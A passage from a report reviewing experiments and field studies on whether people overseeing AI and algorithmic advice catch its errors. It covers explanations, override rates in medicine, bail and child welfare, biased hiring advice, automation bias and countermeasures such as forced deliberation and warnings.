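The ranges show how the result varied with whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected roughly seven in ten wrong diagnoses, about as many as those shown hardly any explanation. Those shown the list of five followed most of the wrong diagnoses, and step-by-step reasoning looks helpful for catching errors only in comparison with that list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others.

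Part of the gain over the plain diagnosis probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 15 of 20 cases to 16. Radiologists also followed right diagnoses a little more often when they saw the reasoning. The step-by-step group still did better than the plain-diagnosis group after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this also removes the cases where AI help made the most difference. The figures for wrong diagnoses are uncertain because they rest on four cases for the step-by-step format and five for the plain one.

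An experiment on teaching shows more clearly how written reasons can persuade. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants had learned to count praise as effective if it was specific and credited the student's effort. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. Participants judged 20 items without AI, 20 with GPT-4's verdict alone, and 60 with its verdict plus written reasons, highlighted phrases or both.

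On items the AI got wrong, the tutors judged 48% correctly without AI, 34% when they saw its verdict and 25% when they also saw written reasons. The figures for the other participants were 46%, 25% and 20%. Reasons also made people less likely to reject right verdicts. The rate of these false alarms fell from 21% to 16% among the tutors and from 13% to 12% in the other group. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, and highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of mistake.

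In signal detection terms, the reasons changed people's readiness to reject but did not improve their ability to tell right from wrong. The measure of that ability, d′, calculated from the average rates, was about 0.4 for the tutors with the verdict alone and 0.3 with reasons, and about 0.4 both times for the others. These are low scores, and neither group matched the AI's accuracy. People spent 10 to 12 seconds on each item with reasons, compared with 6 or 7 on the verdict alone, so they had not skipped the explanations.

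Whether praise is effective is a matter of judgment, and the AI's reasons gave participants no separate fact to check. Participants did have facts to check in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026). The experiment showed 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw no reasons. Everyone could click to open the two documents the model had based its verdict on without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

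| | Chose more research when the verdict was wrong | Chose more research when the verdict was right |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 64% | 27% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 61% | 24% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 68% | 29% |

The columns show the catch rate and the false-alarm rate if a request for more research counts as a rejection. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, and d′ was about 1.0 in each. Warren and colleagues had expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but some participants found them confusing.

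Participants said they used the documents more than anything else. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in an earlier experiment with links to outside websites, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The ease of opening the documents may explain some of the difference. In early trials of this experiment, people focused so much on the documents that they paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make them consider its verdict.

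People who saw reasons opened fewer documents. In the two groups with reasons, 55% and 57% opened them all, compared with 83% in the group without. The groups with reasons still caught about as many errors, so the reasons may have saved them some reading. Warren and colleagues believe that access to evidence let participants judge the AI well, but the experiment can't prove this because every group had the documents.

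### Convincing reasons and sound ones

If people can tell good reasons from bad ones, explanations could help even when nobody can check the answer directly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) investigated what happens when the reasons are nonsense. Its AI system recommends insulin doses and lists the patient facts that raised or lowered each one. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds.

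The clinicians' doses differed from those chosen by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without the AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with its explanation as well. The last improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Confidence rose at every step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. The gain in accuracy came mainly from clinicians with one to three years' experience.

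For ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one. They shuffled the facts and their effects, and experts confirmed that none of the results made medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially among junior clinicians, so the clinicians were responding to the content of an explanation and not just its presence. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so it doesn't show how often clinicians abandoned a good dose rather than just feeling less sure of it. A bad dose with a plausible explanation is more dangerous for an overseer than a good dose with a faulty one.

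*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with their confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. When a team's first answer was right, the team switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

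The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and calculated how well each one predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose the AI's answer. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The team's choice depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or resembled the question in meaning (66%). Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question, was among the top six predictors of both. When explanations cited specific clues, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

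This is a good reason to want explanations that cite evidence, but it does not prove that they cause better decisions. Nobody varied the explanations at random, and an AI system may be more likely to cite the right clue when its answer is correct. A language model may also rate an explanation highly because the answer is correct. In team discussions, players cited the explanations in only 4.4% of the decisions to revise an answer, and agreement between AI systems in 55%. Agreement between a team and an AI system could mislead the team. When a team's first answer was wrong, one of its AI systems gave the same answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

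### Does cheap checking explain the results?

The explanation that best fits these experiments is that reasons help people reject wrong outputs when the reasons make the answer easier to check, and otherwise mostly persuade people to accept it. In the tutoring study, the reasons gave people nothing to check and made them more likely to accept the output. In the fact-checking study, everyone already had an easy way to check, and the reasons made no clear difference. The radiology study fits less clearly, because step-by-step reasoning gave radiologists something to compare with the scan, but they rejected no more wrong diagnoses than the group with the plain output.

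The apartment experiments are harder to explain. The formula made checking possible, since anyone could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, yet people who saw the formula corrected the model less. Perhaps finding the relevant figure also took effort. The note about the unusual layout reduced that effort by telling people where to look. The effort of checking therefore includes noticing that there is something to check, and an explanation may make this harder if it adds a lot of detail.

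Vasconcelos found that explanations reduced over-reliance more clearly when the task was hard, but with Bansal and colleagues' book reviews, they seemed to help where the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Both results could be right if explanations help most with problems that are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. But that doesn't explain why highlighted words helped with book reviews and hurt with beer reviews, which are about equally easy to read. Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that people had learned to distrust the AI after obvious mistakes seems more plausible there, and it has little to do with the explanations.

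The effort of checking also can't be the only reason people accept wrong advice. Chen and colleagues' participants spent extra time reading the reasons and over-relied more. When participants saw only the verdict, the trained tutors, who had some knowledge of the subject, accepted fewer wrong verdicts than the others, but the difference was no longer significant once written reasons were added.

The wording of an AI's output can affect people's decisions even when it includes no explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and send either medical help or the police. Without AI, neither group showed bias. The researchers then gave some participants advice from a model they had trained to suggest the police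 more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model recommended an action, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for these men as for others. The disparity disappeared when the model only flagged a risk of violence.

A flag gives no reasons, but it leaves the person to decide what to do about the risk. Adam and colleagues think this let people use their own judgment. They also suggest that clinicians may have noticed how often the biased model flagged calls and found it unreasonable. Either way, an organisation that wants its overseers to resist bad advice shouldn't assume that adding reasons is the best way to change what they see.

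Reviews of the field do not yet give a firm average for the effect of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. In several, explanations that used similar cases or familiar medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better ratings. This agrees with Buçinca and colleagues' results for explanations that showed similar meals. Heatmaps and other explanations that mark influential parts of an image more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effects on decisions were less clear.

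Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile. They treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would also apply to the insulin study, which had eight. They also excluded 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

The experiments also used AI systems that failed far more often than a workplace would normally accept. The AI was wrong on 16% of Bansal and colleagues' reviews, 20% of the tutoring items and half of the fact-checking claims, compared with 5% of awards in the invented welfare office. By the formula above, a check worth 12 cents when half the outputs are wrong is worth 1.2 cents when 5% are. An explanation that made checking quick enough to be worthwhile in the fact-checking study might therefore still leave it too slow for Marta.

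## What do studies of overrides show?

Most experiments on explanations take place online or in a laboratory, but hospitals, courts and welfare agencies record what happens when staff override a computer's advice. These records seldom show whether the override was right.

### How often people override

Hospital prescribing software has some of the highest override rates. It shows an alert when an order looks dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug, and the doctor can change the order or dismiss the alert. Much of this software uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor still has to decide whether to accept a machine's output. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates of 46% to 96%. *Mixed methods study of medication-related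 decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that staff observed on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

Some officials who use profiling tools and risk scores, by contrast, rarely override them. Advisers in Polish job centres changed the category assigned by the algorithm in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the digital-rights group Panoptykon. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate inmates' risk of reoffending, and the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that they disagreed with it about 3% of the time.

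Neither figure shows whether these people are competent. Doctors may dismiss most alerts because most alerts are useless. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and judged only 28 clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians who see enough false alerts can start overriding them out of habit and overlook the true ones.

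A low override rate may mean that the system is usually right, but in Poland it may also be low because managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Fear of blame may also lower the rate. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation is less likely to be blamed if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. New information about the defendant therefore can't be the whole explanation.

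Studies that compare override rates with results also have mixed findings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites one in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations often made worse hires. In another, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they knew more.

### Grading the doctors' overrides

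The most direct way to check whether an override was right is to ask an expert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors typically went back to the patient's records and graded each override as appropriate or not. The results varied widely. Reviewers approved 44% to 89% of overrides of dose alerts, but only 14% to 57% of overrides of alerts about older patients. For drug interaction alerts, reviewers in one intensive care study approved none of the overrides, while those in another study approved 84%.

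Some of that gap may come from the reviewers, because each study used its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied those criteria in the same way. The criteria also depended heavily on the doctor's stated reason, which was most often that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Even so, the grades show differences that override rates don't capture. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices where prescribers overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68% appropriate in a sample of 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covered drugs that can harm the kidneys, prescribers overrode 78% of alerts, and reviewers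 judged only 29% of the 289 overrides they checked to be appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides in the first study risked a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

The share of overrides that are appropriate is a better score than the override rate. Marta and Jonas, the invented welfare officials, each reject 60 awards, but half of Marta's rejections are right, compared with 8% of Jonas's. However, an official who rejected one blatantly wrong award a month and approved the other 49 wrong ones would score 100% with a catch rate of 2%. To calculate a catch rate, reviewers must also grade a sample of the outputs that people accepted. Many studies grade only the overrides, though the study that found 28 relevant alerts in 382 included 182 that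 doctors had not overridden.

### The fault that tested call workers by accident

Some of the best field evidence that people can correct a machine comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The score came from two predictions based on public records: whether the authorities would remove a child from the home, and whether someone would call about the child again. A worker then decided whether to send the case for investigation. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the tool flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

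For some time, a fault caused the tool to read certain facts in the records as zero and show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done.

| What the worker saw | Share of cases the worker sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| A mandatory flag (all cases) | 66% |
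| A mandatory flag raised by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |

Workers were much better at noticing danger the tool had missed than at dismissing danger it had wrongly reported. They overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, but also 34% of all flags. If the recalculated scores count as correct, the workers' sensitivity (d′) is only slightly above 0.2 for the flags and about 0.8 for the scores that were too low. Cases that deserved a mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

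The investigators' findings support the workers' judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers did not ignore the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a flag before it arrived, and 71% afterwards. But they may have given the score limited weight and decided mostly from the call and the records, which would produce the same pattern without anyone noticing that a particular score was wrong. They also did not discover the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered it if the screen had shown the facts behind each score, but that they might then have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records. Finding this kind of fault is a job for someone who monitors the whole system.

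De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could look up the correct facts in the county's database and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. People hired later might do worse. The type of fault probably helped too, since a worker who opened the file could see a family's history that the tool had counted as zero.

People can be more likely to catch some kinds of error than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts in which some sentencing recommendations were wrong because of human mistakes. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Perhaps people correct errors more readily when the correction goes in the direction they already favour. A test of an overseer should therefore include errors in both directions.

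Most of the wrong scores in the accident were close to the correct ones. A mistaken flag could mean that the tool showed 18 where it should have shown 17, and no worker could be expected to spot that. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with it may have been right about the child.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Often nobody can check whether an override was right, because the override prevents the outcome that would have shown it. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge releases 80 and detains 20. The court can see that eight of the 80 missed a court date or were arrested again before trial, but it can't learn how many of the other 20 would have done the same if released.

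The four possibilities in the table fit the court's records equally well. A recommendation counts as wrong if the defendant would have missed court or been arrested again after release.

| How many of the 20 would have done so? | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 8 (0%) | 20 of 92 (22%) |
| 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| 12 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 20 | 20 of 28 (71%) | 0 of 72 (0%) |

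In the second row, the judge's choice of the 20 was no better than random, while in the last row every detention was justified. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the outcome, or "label", exists only for the people the decision-maker selected. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and Allegheny County had it with calls it did not investigate.

One response is to calculate the best and worst cases. Angelova and colleagues did this for bail judges in a large US city and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of them might do worse than the algorithm, a range too wide to be useful.

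Their main method relies on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In the invented example, the judge releases 80% of defendants, and 10% of those released get into trouble. Suppose a more lenient colleague releases 90%, and 12% of them get into trouble. If the trend continues in a straight line, 14% would get into trouble under a judge who released everyone. That means about 14 of the first judge's 100 defendants would have got into trouble if she had released them all. Eight of them were among the 80 she released, so the other six must be among the 20 she detained. She therefore detained 6 of the 14 who would have got into trouble (a catch rate of 43%) and 14 of the 86 who would not (a false-alarm rate of 16%).

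Angelova and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation to estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided whom to release. For each judge, they set the algorithm's cutoff so that it releases the same share of defendants as the judge does, starting with those at lowest risk. They then compare the two misconduct rates, where misconduct means missed court dates and new arrests. Because the release rates match, a judge doesn't look better just for being strict.

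The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Judges must see comparable defendants.
- The trend must continue beyond the most lenient judge, where there are no data. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extending it and got similar results.
- The judges must be trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires that, and the results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences separately.

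The last assumption would be harder to defend in hiring or sentencing, where people may legitimately pursue several aims at once.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied judges' pretrial decisions in one city from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age and previous arrests, and gives the judge two risk scores and a recommendation. The researchers found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

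The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a log of overrides would not have identified them. Age, politics and years on the job would not have helped much either, though the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to come from how judges used facts the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic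 factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since it does not prove that these habits caused the difference in results.

These findings look much worse for human oversight than the child-welfare study, but the two tasks differ. Call workers could look up a fact that the tool had got wrong, whereas judges had to predict what a person would do in the coming months. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the workers' decisions with what a working tool would have displayed, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether people could beat a working tool. People may be good at catching a malfunction and still make decisions worse when the system works as intended.

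### Following fair and unfair advice

An experiment can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by recording everyone's results before anyone makes a choice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, did this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals could earn more if their choices did better.

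About a third of the professionals chose without help. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. One favoured men and Germans, while the other ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told these professionals which kind of system they had, but the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one.

Accounts of the study differ on how often the professionals followed the AI's recommendations. A conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, puts it at 55% of cases. The full report gives 55% as the rate for the strongest recommendations only, so the rate across all recommendations was probably lower. A coin toss between two applicants would match the AI's choice 50% of the time, so the advice had little influence on any single decision.

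Ignoring the AI's recommendations did not lead recruiters to better applicants. The people they chose averaged about 60 correct sums with either AI and 59 without one, not significantly better than picking at random. Applicants recommended by the discriminatory AI averaged 65, and those recommended by the fair AI averaged 61. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers trained both systems on the same applicants and, as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* acknowledges, had no separate group to test them on.

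Even this weak influence shifted results. The discriminatory AI moved choices towards men and Germans. The fair AI reduced the gender gap, but German professionals still favoured German applicants. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so they did not reliably correct the AI's bias and sometimes added their own.

They also had little insight into their own behavior. Those who said they had relied on the AI followed it no more than the others, and the professionals rated the two systems as equally fair, even though they knew which one they were using. An employer will therefore learn very little by asking overseers how critically they treat a system's advice.

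In a résumé-screening experiment at the University of Washington, people followed biased advice far more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants chose once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

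| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | People chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Extreme bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People's choices differed significantly from the AI's only when the bias was extreme, and even then the difference was small. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Some people who called the recommendations poor still changed their choices to match them.

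The result from Wilson and colleagues is strong evidence that biased advice influences people, but weaker evidence that they can't detect bias. Each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, which was not enough to reveal a pattern. The four main candidates were also equally qualified, so no single choice among them was wrong. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which people picked the unsuitable candidate.

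Taking an implicit association test for unconscious prejudice before a hiring task may reduce bias, but the effect looks less certain than the publicity suggests. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped 13% when participants took the test first. Wilson and colleagues found that task order mattered, but none of their direct comparisons between people who took the test first and people who took it afterwards was statistically significant.

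Differences in design may explain why people followed the AI about 90% of the time in one experiment and barely more often than chance in the other. In Washington, the candidates were equally good, so the recommendation could break a tie. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in age, education and income, and the professionals had just seen a table of their own preferences, which may have encouraged them to rely on those. An override rate from one set-up is therefore a poor guide to what the same people would do in another. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, AI and the two together, so it isn't clear which experiment is closer to a real personnel department.

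## Why do trained people miss errors, and what raises catch rates?

Training people to use AI critically does not reliably stop its mistakes from misleading them. In a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025 and published in *NEJM AI*, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's suggestions unaltered, while the other half got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

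The group given planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Its first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw unaltered suggestions. If the groups did equally well on those, first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 29 percentage points lower in the group given errors, at roughly 62%. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the difference may have been larger among those who read the wrong suggestions.

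### Is it the machine or the wrong answer?

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, which also occurs when the advice comes from a person. To separate this from automation bias, the trial would have needed another group that received the same wrong suggestions labelled as a colleague's. If that group did just as badly, automation bias would not explain the result.

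*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to advice when they think it comes from an AI rather than a human expert. Each of 265 physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy about equally under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. These results may not extend beyond short online cases like the ones in the study.

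The Pakistani trial also lacked a group with no advice. Its comparison group had ChatGPT's real suggestions, which may have raised its score, so part of the gap could come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. This matters little for an overseer's catch rate, because a missed error counts the same whatever its cause, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. If people follow wrong advice from anyone, telling them to be suspicious of machines addresses only part of the problem.

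### How wrong advice gets through

One mechanism is anchoring, in which a figure that people see early pulls their own estimate towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts saw the same images with an AI system's estimates. On average, the second answer was close to a weighted mean of the two:

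final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

An expert who had estimated 20% would therefore end up near 30% if the AI estimated 40%. That could change what happens to the patient, since a common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. The AI led an expert from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and from the wrong side to the right side in 29.

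It is sensible to move halfway towards an adviser who is as good as you are, and the experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI than without it. But the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though less far. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

Time pressure increased the AI's influence on the experts. They had ten seconds for half of the images, and on those the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They crossed to the wrong side of the threshold 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without, but with the countdown their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also reports greater reliance, though Rosbach and colleagues cite other research in which people relied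 on automation less when time was short. A countdown also only roughly imitates a heavy caseload.

A run of correct outputs may also make people less careful. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers sorted pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, with a label from a simulated AI above each picture. The AI mislabelled ten of the 60 pictures, all of the same type and none among the first ten shown. In the first of three experiments, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy followed more of the wrong labels on the last five mislabelled pictures than on the first five. Afterwards they put its error rate at 22%, above the true 17%, so they had not come to think it was perfect. The experiment didn't vary the AI's record, so it can't prove that success caused the growing reliance, and the second experiment found no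 clear increase.

Expertise gives partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use the standard BI-RADS scale to grade how suspicious each image looked. The supposed AI suggested the right grade for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and the wrong grade for 12 of the next 40.

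| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. All the radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so we can't use the table to separate the harm of wrong suggestions from the help of right ones.

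*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did compare readings with and without AI, and its results were more encouraging for experienced readers. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. But the study had only nine readers, and each percentage is based on 30 readings.

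### Judging first and forced deliberation

Tests of overseers, and of methods meant to help them catch more errors, should count false alarms as well as catches. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI's advice was correct in about two-thirds of those trials.

The obvious way to reduce anchoring is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", design features meant to make people think a decision through. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered an answer with an explanation, and a quarter of its answers were wrong. Some participants saw the AI's answer at once, while others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or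 click to see it.

| | No AI | Answer shown at once | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person rejected its ingredient | – | 36% | 52% |
| AI wrong: person chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right: person chose another ingredient | – | about 28% | about 33% |
| All meals: person chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The third row is estimated from the averages in the other rows. Forced deliberation raised the catch rate by 16 points and probably raised false alarms by about five points, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Many of the extra rejections led to the right answer, since the share of people who found it rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI did far better on those meals, which shows that the AI's wrong answers misled people who could have found the right answer alone.

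The same trade-off would be worse in the invented welfare office, where only 5% of proposals are wrong. If the catch rate rose by 16 points and the false-alarm rate by five, overseers reviewing 1,000 proposals would catch eight more wrong awards but reject about 48 more correct ones. The office would benefit only if a missed error did at least six times as much harm as a wrongful override.

Deciding first did not clearly beat the other two forms of forced deliberation. This fits Fogliato and colleagues' finding that asking people for their own answer first made no clear difference to accuracy. Hiding the AI's answer may still work better than telling people to disregard it. In an experiment reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels despite instructions to ignore them.

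Forced deliberation also takes time, and people liked and trusted the AI less in the designs where they caught more of its errors. An office that let its staff choose the screen they liked most might well end up with the lowest catch rate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add to mental load and worsen performance.

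### Warnings

A warning takes much less effort. Vicente and Matute tested two kinds in three experiments. In the first, they told students either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong or that 80% were correct. In the other two, they told online volunteers that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people rejected the wrong labels while the AI was on.

| Experiment | Message | Catch rate with message | Catch rate without |
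|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 87% | 71% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 80% | 71% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can make mistakes | 83% | 70% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can make mistakes | 68% | 65% |

False alarms stayed at about 1% to 2% in every group, so the warnings did not just make people reject more of everything. But the benefit was inconsistent. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the mislabelled pictures, and the two ways of giving the figure did not differ significantly from each other. The third experiment repeated the second with more people, and the warnings had no significant benefit while the AI was on. A group working without AI in that experiment got 96% of the same pictures right, much better than the warned people who had the AI.

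The warning seemed to help more with people's later decisions. After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still got 24% of those pictures wrong. People who had used it with a warning got 15% wrong, and people who had never used it got 6% wrong.

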